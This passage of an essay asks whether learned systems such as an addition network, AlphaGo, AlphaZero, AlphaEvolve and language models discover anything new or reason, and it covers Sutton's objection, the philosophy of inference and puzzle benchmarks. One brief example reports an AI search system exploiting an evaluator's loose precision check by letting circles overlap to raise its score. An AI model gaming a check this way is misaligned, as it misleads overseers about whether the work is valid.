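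None of this violates the data processing inequality, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, regardless of whether that structure is useful or already known. The researchers think a learned program can probably exceed the one that made its data by any amount, but they haven't proved it. In a further test with rule 54, once a network had enough computing power to work through the steps one by one, it seems to have found the short rule, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The rich structure was partly a way of coping with too little computing power. People, including astronomers, also use shortcuts for this reason, and this isn't considered a fault in their work.

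Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computer simulations. Sceptics hold that a simulation only draws out what its equations and starting values already imply, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn consider an imaginary program, trained on scans of many ancient pots, that reconstructs the missing part of a broken one. Climate scientists write the equations for their simulations, but nobody has equations for the style of Iberian pottery, so the program has to extract the regularities itself. Khosrowi and Finn tentatively suggest that its reconstruction could therefore give new knowledge to archaeologists who cannot extract those regularities from the same scans.

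The sceptical case is weakest in its reliance on an ideal reasoner. Given 3,830 sums, such a reasoner would see the ring at once and learn nothing new from the network's method, but it would also have learned nothing new from any theorem ever proved. "New" in a sense that matters means new to some limited reasoner or field, and the inequality doesn't apply to that kind of novelty.

### Copied

The simplest form of the argument is that learned systems copy their training data. They sometimes do, as when a language model recites the Gettysburg Address. But such examples show only that particular outputs are copied, and the general argument requires that all of them are.

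The addition network did copy at first, memorising the training sums for roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. It did not yet use the five circles to produce its answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its accuracy hardly changed on both the training sums and the rest. But Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies made its answers on the training sums worse and worse over this period, because it was shifting from memory to calculation. Its accuracy jumped only afterwards, from about 9,400 to 14,000 passes, as the penalty on large numbers cleared away the memorised answers.

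So the network could correctly answer the same training sum twice, once from memory and once by rotating around a circle. Even if an answer is in the training data, the network may not have copied it, and it could not have copied the answers to the 8,939 sums that were not in the data.

Tracing the outputs of a language model is much harder. Researchers can search the training text for the same words, which catches recitation. They can also estimate how much an output would change if a given document had been missing from training, which can detect influence from documents that share no wording with the output. But a document can influence an answer without containing it. A single worked example of long division, for instance, might affect a model's answers to thousands of other divisions. A study that traces an answer to its sources therefore has to establish whether they supplied the answer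 or a method for finding it.

### Sutton's case against supervised learning

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, has a subtler objection. He grants that generative models produce new things but denies that the new things are any good. His recorded talk *AI Creativity and Discovery* starts from an old joke about a review that calls a piece of research both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good.

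He thinks this describes any model that has learned only from examples. Each choice such a model makes is either novel because it is random or good because it is based on the training data, but "never both at the same time". Discovery, he says, requires trying variations, evaluating them, and keeping the best. Evolution and reinforcement learning both work this way. In supervised learning, of which pretraining is the main case, a program learns to match given examples. This gives the model no way to evaluate what it generates, so any novelty it produces "flickers away and is lost".

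Sutton limits the claim by exempting systems that check their results against a goal, such as AlphaGo, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code. He also accepts that when a person asks for several pictures and picks the best, the whole process is a discovery.

A language model's choice of word can be both random and shaped by its training data, so the either/or at the start of Sutton's argument doesn't hold up. Suppose that a model continuing a bedtime story gives the next word a 30% chance of being "dragon", a 5% chance of being "lighthouse" and almost no chance of being "of". Training shaped these odds, and the model picks from them at random. If it picks "lighthouse", the word may be both unexpected and apt. Later in the talk, Sutton himself says that variation in practice is always "partly informed and partly blind", which is a good description of how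 a language model picks a word.

Sutton's argument then depends entirely on evaluation. The addition network is a problem for it, because the network was trained only by supervised learning, yet its procedure was good and new relative to its data. Sutton could answer that the researchers supplied the evaluation along with the right answers. They did, but that means supervised learning includes evaluation during training, and his complaint applies only to what a finished model does afterwards. He similarly concedes that the random numbers a network starts from provide some variation, though only once. His argument therefore doesn't rule out that supervised learning can discover something new to the world, although this case doesn't show that it can, because mathematicians already knew the trigonometry.

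Sutton also conflates being new with being recognised as new. If a model writes a hundred proofs and one of them is correct and unlike anything in the literature, that proof is new before anybody checks it. He is right that it is of little use until then, because a mathematician who can't tell it from the ninety-nine bad ones is not much better off than before. His three steps are hard to fault as an account of what it takes to do science, and they explain why progress might come sooner where results are easy to check. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* notes that how far the method extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests is an open question.

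His criticism doesn't cover many current language models anyway, because their makers add reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how the criticism could be extended to them, on the grounds that people also build the tasks these models practise on, so even this learning comes from people. People do build the tasks, but setting an exercise is not the same as supplying its solution, as Turing pointed out about teachers.

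### The version that survives

The argument is right that a learned program cannot report a fact about the world if neither its data nor its prompt contains any evidence of it. A language model can't report how a coin landed in a room that nobody has described to it, and a new theory in physics will still need measurements. People have the same limit, so it gives no reason to think that only machines recombine.

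Another defensible version of the argument is that a given output, or most of what a given model produces, is a copy or a small edit of something in its training data. This can be true, and very likely is for a lot of everyday machine-written prose. But it needs evidence in each case, and general facts about how networks work can't supply that evidence.

Heninger's predictions, which run to 2050, are also relevant here, apart from his argument about spans. An experiment could settle them by training a model on Euclidean geometry, with every trace of hyperbolic geometry removed from its data, and seeing what it does. Removing those traces would be laborious. Heninger remarks that most collections of text in a single language contain scraps of others, which someone would have to remove first. Nanda and colleagues were able to run a clean experiment of this sort because their whole subject consisted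 of 12,769 facts.

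## Strategies that game-playing and search programs found for themselves

Games allow a cleaner experiment than Heninger's test with Euclidean geometry, because it is easy to train a game-playing program without showing it any human games. Google DeepMind did this with the board game Go. In 2016, its earlier program AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, played what is probably the most famous move ever made by a machine.

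### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators because it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players usually prefer the third or fourth.

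*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui a few months earlier. The version that played Lee Sedol used a similar approach. A policy network assigns a probability to every legal move. The designers first trained one to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an internet Go server, after which it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

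Finally, AlphaGo's designers trained a value network to predict from a position which side would win. When trained on human games, the network mostly memorised the results, and its error was about twice as large on new games as on the games it had trained on. The designers solved this by training it on one position from each of 30 million games that the improved player had played against itself. AlphaGo therefore learned to judge positions largely from games that no person had played, although the player in those games had first been trained to imitate people.

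During a match, AlphaGo combines these networks in a search, which repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the tree of moves it has already examined, always taking the move *a* with the highest *Q*(*a*) + *u*(*a*). *Q*(*a*) is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus *u*(*a*) is proportional to *P*(*a*)/(1 + *N*(*a*)), where *P*(*a*) is the imitator's probability for the move and *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it.
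2. When it reaches a new position, it uses the imitator to give each legal move there a probability.
3. It scores the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played out to the end.
4. It updates *Q* and *N* for every move on the path.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

After the match, Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Suppose the imitator gave a rival move a 30% chance. The rival's bonus starts out 3,000 times larger, so the search visits it much more often. But the bonus shrinks with every visit, and after 2,999 visits it equals that of an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A small advantage in average result is then enough to draw most further visits to the unlikely move. Since AlphaGo plays the most visited move, something like this must have happened with move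 37. The imitator gave it a very low probability, but the search kept finding that it led to good positions.

Odds of 1 in 10,000 that a human would play AlphaGo's move make it surprising, but not necessarily new. If each of the 30 million training positions had offered one move that unlikely, people would still have played about 3,000 of them. Google gave the same odds for move 78, which won Lee the fourth game. AlphaGo added a reason to play such a move in that position, which came from its learned evaluation, while the search procedure was its programmers' work.

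### Learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned only from games against itself. It started with the rules of Go, a search algorithm and a network with random starting weights. It therefore could not have been rearranging human games, as a critic could say of AlphaGo, which started from them.

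In each position, the network produces move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of who will win. A search of 1,600 simulations then produces better move probabilities, *π*. After the game, training adjusts the network's numbers *θ* to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²,

where *z* is the actual result and the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises differences between the network's probabilities and the search's. The third is a penalty on large numbers inside the network, the kind of penalty that the addition network also needed. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to imitate.

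After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0 under match conditions. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training.

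AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play. About 47 hours into training, the one it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training.

In Boden's terms, the sequences that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered were psychologically new, meaning new to the program, while the previously unknown variation was historically new, meaning no one had found it before. AlphaGo Zero had no human strategies to recombine, though Heninger could still call every strategy it found a recombination of legal moves.

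AlphaZero also learned chess through self-play, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can still be read from its hidden states with good accuracy, probably because those concepts help in playing the game well. A program that learns without people may therefore still learn much of what people know, and it takes more work to find what it has learned beyond that.

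### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In 2017, Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* reported that professional Go players were copying AlphaGo's unorthodox openings in tournaments, even though nobody fully understood why they worked. The players were not yet clearly winning more, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow up the moves.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for a more systematic way to transfer what a program has learned. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector *v*, a list of weights on the numbers in one layer of AlphaZero's hidden states. To find one, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line it rejected. They then look for a *v* with as few nonzero weights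 as possible that satisfies

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the hidden states along the chosen and rejected lines. Suppose that *v* simply adds two of these numbers together. If the totals are 5, 6 and 7 along the chosen line and 4, 4 and 3 along the rejected one, *v* meets the condition and may stand for something the chosen plan increases. The researchers reversed the inequality to find concepts that a plan avoids.

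This procedure produces many vectors that are useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas learned late in training. Next they tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the early version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

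The last filter was for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and compared how well the two sets of hidden states could reconstruct the concept's vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always did better, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every thousand candidates passed all the filters.

This is close to measuring the "span" in Heninger's argument. In one layer, 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while the same number from human games spanned 7,857. But the comparison measures what human games produce inside AlphaZero's network, which is only a rough guide to what grandmasters know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

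Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
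| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies the seemingly wasted move. White can later give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. This sacrifice gives White the better position if the pawn has advanced, but a lost one otherwise.

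Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them was hard enough that a world champion missed it. Schut and colleagues describe many of the concepts as known elements combined in ways that go against the usual human principles. These concepts are recombinations in one sense, but AlphaZero worked out the elements for itself.

The study is good evidence that AlphaZero's play contains ideas that strong players can use but don't readily find. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned particular concepts. No comparison group studied other difficult AlphaZero puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from learning to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. The sample is also tiny. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for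 three and fell for two. With that average, the standard error must be at least 0.3 if the concepts are treated as separate observations, so the gain is less certain than they report.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A game-playing program can learn from whether it wins. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve extend this idea to problems where a computer can score a proposed solution. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the best go back into the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system also keeps some variety in the population, for instance by evolving separate groups of programs on "islands", because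 otherwise versions of one early success might fill the whole population.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, had its best-known success with cap sets, which the card game Set can illustrate. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features with three possible values each, such as red, green or purple. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards with no sets in it, and the largest in the ordinary game has 20 cards. A version with eight features would have 6,561 cards. The largest cap set anyone had found for that version contained 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512.

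People had written most of the program, which adds cards one at a time in order of priority. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. That function is short, readable code, so anybody can inspect the method, which is far easier than extracting a concept from AlphaZero's hidden states.

AlphaEvolve can rewrite larger programs. In 2025, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to help prove new limits on how closely an efficient program can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities).

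### The model, the selection and the choice of problem

One way to study where the novelty in such a system comes from is to remove a part and measure what is lost. Silver and colleagues did this with the final, larger AlphaGo Zero, which was rated 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015, so search contributes a great deal to its strength. But the search uses the network to suggest and judge moves, and the network learned from earlier searches, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the result.

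Evidence also suggests that the design of the evolutionary loop affects results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The system also beat two other open systems on 6 of 9 problems with matched settings and budgets. The second comparison is more informative because the systems differed mostly in how they varied and selected programs.

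People do more than pose the question. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. For example, if an evaluator checks a packing of circles to only three decimal places, the system may raise its score by letting the circles overlap slightly. Someone has to notice the overlap and fix the evaluator.

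This is closer to guiding the search than to posing a problem, and the people who did it deserve part of the credit. Still, a person can write an evaluator that counts cards and checks for trios without having any idea how to find 512 cards that contain no trio. People chose the problem and the standard of success, and they designed the search procedure. That procedure, a loop of model and evaluator, found a new answer and a new rule for assigning priorities.

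### Weak play that beats superhuman programs

The best evidence against crediting these programs with human-like concepts comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. These adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. For comparison, Lantz's *go lives* reports that Shin Jinseo, the top human player, took a two-stone handicap in a match against KataGo, lost the first game and won the next two.

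The adversaries do not play Go well. In the main attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stays high until it can no longer save the ring. The attack also works on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts can learn to carry it out unaided. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

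A competent amateur judges whether a group is in danger by counting the empty points next to it, which works whether the group is a ring or a lump. KataGo evidently learned something that gives the same results in ordinary games but fails on an unusual shape. People have blind spots too, as the grandmaster's bishop move showed. But a strong player who lost to the same trick a few times would learn to avoid it, so the persistence of KataGo's weakness is more informative than the first defeat.

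In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The network's rating falls from about 2,750 in ordinary chess towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Much of its skill apparently depends on familiar arrangements, although the principles of attack and defence are the same in both games.

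A strategy can be new and effective even if the evaluation behind it fails elsewhere, so these failures don't discredit move 37 or the cap set of size 512. They do affect what we should infer from a concept extracted from AlphaZero, because the grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero, which may itself be wrong. The ring attack is also a learned strategy. It came from training against KataGo, it succeeds where ordinary expert play fails, and people understood it well enough to use it themselves.

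## What reasoning is, and whether language models do it

KataGo misjudges rings of stones. A Go player might call this poor reasoning, or say that the program wasn't reasoning at all. Choosing between these descriptions requires a definition of reasoning. A natural one is reaching a conclusion because the premises support it.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, imagine someone looking for her keys. She thinks that they are either in her bag or in her jacket, and that they aren't in her jacket, so she concludes that they are in her bag. She could have arrived at the same belief without reasoning from those premises:

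- by lookup, if she keeps a list of where things are and it has "keys: bag" on it;
- by association, if thinking of her keys always brings her bag to mind;
- by mere causation, if a hypnotist has made her believe it whenever a bell rings.

Suppose the second premise had been that the keys aren't in her bag. She would have concluded by reasoning that they were in her jacket, whereas the list, the habit and the bell would still have led her to the bag. So one sign of reasoning is that the conclusion changes in the right way when the premises change.

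When one thought depends on what another is about, that is only a sign of reasoning. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. His second thought depends on what the first is about, but he doesn't treat the first as a reason for it.

Links of this sort also break differently from inferences. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine someone who learns that bananas are red and that all the yellow ones she has seen were part of an elaborate prank. When she learns that something is a banana, she will no longer infer that it is yellow. But if an odd experiment has taught her to think of the sun exploding whenever she thinks of the American president, learning that the two are unrelated won't break the habit. To break it, she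 would have to think of each without the other many times.

### The taking condition

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the best-known account of what the depressive lacks. On this account, a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Philosophers call this the taking condition.

Boghossian's standard example is someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. She does this without effort and needn't separately think that the premises support the conclusion. Boghossian holds that she still tacitly takes them to support it. He compares her to someone unlocking a phone, who once learned the steps deliberately and now follows them while thinking about other things.

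Boghossian imposes the condition because we hold people responsible for how they reason. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody blames a person for digesting badly, because she doesn't control it. Inferring must therefore be something she does, with a view about what her premises support. He therefore excludes "machine inferences", since we blame a program's designers, builders or users when it goes wrong. He also excludes animals and the unconscious workings of the human visual system on similar grounds.

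This settles less about machines than it may seem to, because Boghossian says he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him and allows that a simpler one may fit what people call inference in animals and machines. Whether a language model works out its answers or looks them up is also a separate question from whether to blame it.

### Achilles and the tortoise

The taking condition also runs into a puzzle from 1895, by the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise accept two premises about a triangle:

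- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise says he accepts A and B but not yet that Z follows. Achilles therefore asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, and Achilles writes it down, but the Tortoise says he might accept all three premises and still not accept Z. So Achilles needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then (E). When the narrator comes back some months later, they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

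The usual lesson is that a rule of inference can't be just another premise. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion from the premises without first adding another premise to justify the step.

If taking is a belief that A and B support Z, and it works by becoming another premise, then it plays the same role as C and the regress starts. McHugh and Way add that such a belief would need its own justification. Suppose a detective believes that the fingerprints on the weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. She would ordinarily infer this from a general principle about fingerprints and weapons, and that inference would need its own act of taking, and so on.

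Boghossian answers each problem. He says the most basic takings come from intuition, not inference, so they need no earlier takings. To explain how a taking leads to a conclusion, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. She acts on this general intention without inferring anything from it. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* objects that there is still no plausible precedent for a state of this kind guiding an inference, and that requiring such a state is too demanding for people who reason without reflecting. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's original paper, concluded that the taking condition should be dropped.

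Carroll's story also shows that every reasoner has to apply some rule without relying on a statement that the rule is correct, or she would never reach a conclusion. A pocket calculator's circuits apply a method of adding in this way, so the lack of a statement in the calculator that its method is correct doesn't show that it can't reason.

### Accounts without the condition

McHugh and Way replace the taking condition with weaker ones. On their view, a reasoner treats her premises as if they supported her conclusion, but she needn't have any thought about support. It would be irrational to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. Boghossian's supporters take this as a sign that inferring always involves a belief about support. McHugh and Way reply that the combination is irrational in itself, so we don't need such a belief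 to explain the irrationality.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't require awareness either. Their "bare inferential transition" is a step from one thought to another under a logical rule, and it depends on how the thoughts are put together, not on what they are about. They cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" for two and a half seconds, followed by *p* for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made *q* easier to process. When the brief sentence was *q*, the researchers found no such effect for *p*. Association should have worked in both directions, since the first sentence mentioned both *p* and *q*, whereas logic allows only the step from *p* to *q*.

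Some accounts of reasoning require rules that apply across subjects. A system built to infer "the streets are wet" from "it is raining" follows a rule, but the rule is useless for any other subject. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a related distinction by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has learned something about those particular words. A rule such as modus ponens, which goes from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* to *q*, works the same way for cats and for triangles. Buckner has proposed a still weaker standard, which requires general procedures that respond to structure, but not sentence-like thoughts or strict logic. Animals that reason with something like mental maps would meet it.

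On the weaker accounts, researchers can investigate whether a language model reasons. The evidence has to show whether the model reaches its conclusions by a procedure that works across many subjects and usually leads from truths to truths, or by recalling which things tend to go together.

### Whether these definitions fit a transformer

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that what transformers compute doesn't fit the definitions of reasoning in use. Most of those definitions come down to thinking about something logically and systematically in order to reach a conclusion. The argument runs as follows:

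1. A language model turns a context, meaning an input of at most *L* tokens, into probabilities for the next token. Mathematically, this makes it a Markov kernel, a function *κ* that assigns a probability distribution *κ*(· | *x*) to every context *x*.
2. If a model were logical, it would show certain regularities. Rewording *x* in a way that keeps its logic, to give *t*(*x*), should change the distribution by no more than some small amount *ε*. And if *y* follows from *x* by a rule such as modus ponens, *κ*(*y* | *x*) should be at least 1 − *δ*, for some small *δ*.
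3. Training only makes the model match its data. Nothing in it forces *ε* or *δ* to be zero, so whatever logic appears in the output reflects regularities in the data and not logical inference.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.9 and "no" otherwise, but a harmless rewording lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.7. The distance between the two distributions is 0.2, so *ε* is at least 0.2 for this model.

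The first step is correct, but it is true of too many things. A program that proves theorems by explicit logical rules, on a computer with a fixed amount of memory, also assigns a distribution to every input, with all the probability on one output. A kernel specifies how likely each output is for a given input, but not how the output is produced. A printed table of sums up to 99 + 99 and a calculator restricted to the same sums have the same kernel, although only the table is a case of lookup.

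A language model can't work by looking up each context in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, too many to store, so the model has to compute its output for nearly all of them.

The third step confuses what training rewards with what it produces. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Pretraining rewards predicting the next token, so people infer that predicting tokens is all a model does. The modular addition network is a small counterexample, since it learned a method that works for every pair even though its score on the training sums didn't require one.

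Højer is right that nothing guarantees a language model's consistency, and the proposal to measure *ε* and *δ* is a good one. But no one should expect them to be zero in anything that reasons, and a definition that demands perfect consistency would exclude people as well as language models. People are more willing to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, as in "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". Millière and Buckner report that language models show the same bias.

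### Altered problems

Most of the evidence against reasoning in language models comes from slightly changing a familiar problem. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman used a standard puzzle about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A person who reads the label but can't see inside will believe the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, a leading model of the time, still answered that the person would believe this.

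Researchers at Apple ran a similar test with school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Such irrelevant details lowered the models' accuracy by up to 65%.

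These are good reasons to think that the models were matching problems to similar ones from their training. School problems rarely include a number that the solver should ignore. But the results are about models from 2023 and 2024, and they don't show that those models never reasoned. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. A distraction can lower performance without removing competence. Millière and Buckner describe the more recent evidence as mixed. Language models now do as well as people on many tests of logic and can write valid proofs for competition problems, but they can still fail on variants of trick questions such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

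### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025, another group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves. The other three involved jumping checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and ferrying people across a river. A simulator checked every move, so a model could not get credit for reaching the correct ending through illegal moves.

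The researchers compared models that write a long chain of thought with versions that answer more directly. The direct versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the chain of thought helped on harder ones. Both kinds of model failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a chain of thought solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five discs, which takes 31 moves. It failed some of the puzzles with seven discs, solved hardly any with eight and none with ten. Giving the model the correct algorithm didn't help much.

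In his comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens a move, a solution for thirteen discs would take about 82,000, so failure there isn't evidence about reasoning. But eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse unless the model writes out the moves many times as it works. The Apple researchers also found that the models wrote less as they approached the point of collapse, although they were well below the token limit.

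Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't get across under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the study counted the models as failing these puzzles. This was a mistake, but the models were already failing the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

His most useful reply was to ask models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, and they wrote it correctly. So they knew the procedure and could state it, but couldn't carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves. Occasional slips might explain much of that failure. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, would finish a 31-move puzzle 97% of the time but a 1,023-move one only 36% of the time. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Debasish Ray Chawdhuri adds that a person who knows the algorithm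 would almost certainly fail with twenty discs, and that nobody concludes from this that people can't think.

Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but no more than four in the river puzzle with three pairs. Slips over a long solution can't explain a failure that early. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common online, while larger versions of the river puzzle are rarer, as the researchers noted. For the models of early 2025, this contrast is better evidence of dependence on familiar examples than the widely reported collapse.

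### ARC-AGI-3

A test with unfamiliar rules avoids some of these difficulties. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) explains that a model has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan what to do. A model can't recall the answer if the game's rules aren't in its training data.

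In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published after OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, gives the same two scores.

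The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing different companies' models, because the Standard harness treats them alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that Sol also improved with better memory, using settings that kept earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

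It is reasonable to let a model remember its own work when testing whether it can work out new rules, so the higher score isn't necessarily a trick. A person learning a new board game with only her notes from the previous turn would also do worse than one who could remember what she had tried. But the higher score is then a result of the model and the harness together.

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules in its own shorthand. This is much harder to explain as recall than an answer about kiwis. However, the games are closed and deterministic, and ARC Prize warns, according to Live Science, that they leave out much of the real world's open-endedness.

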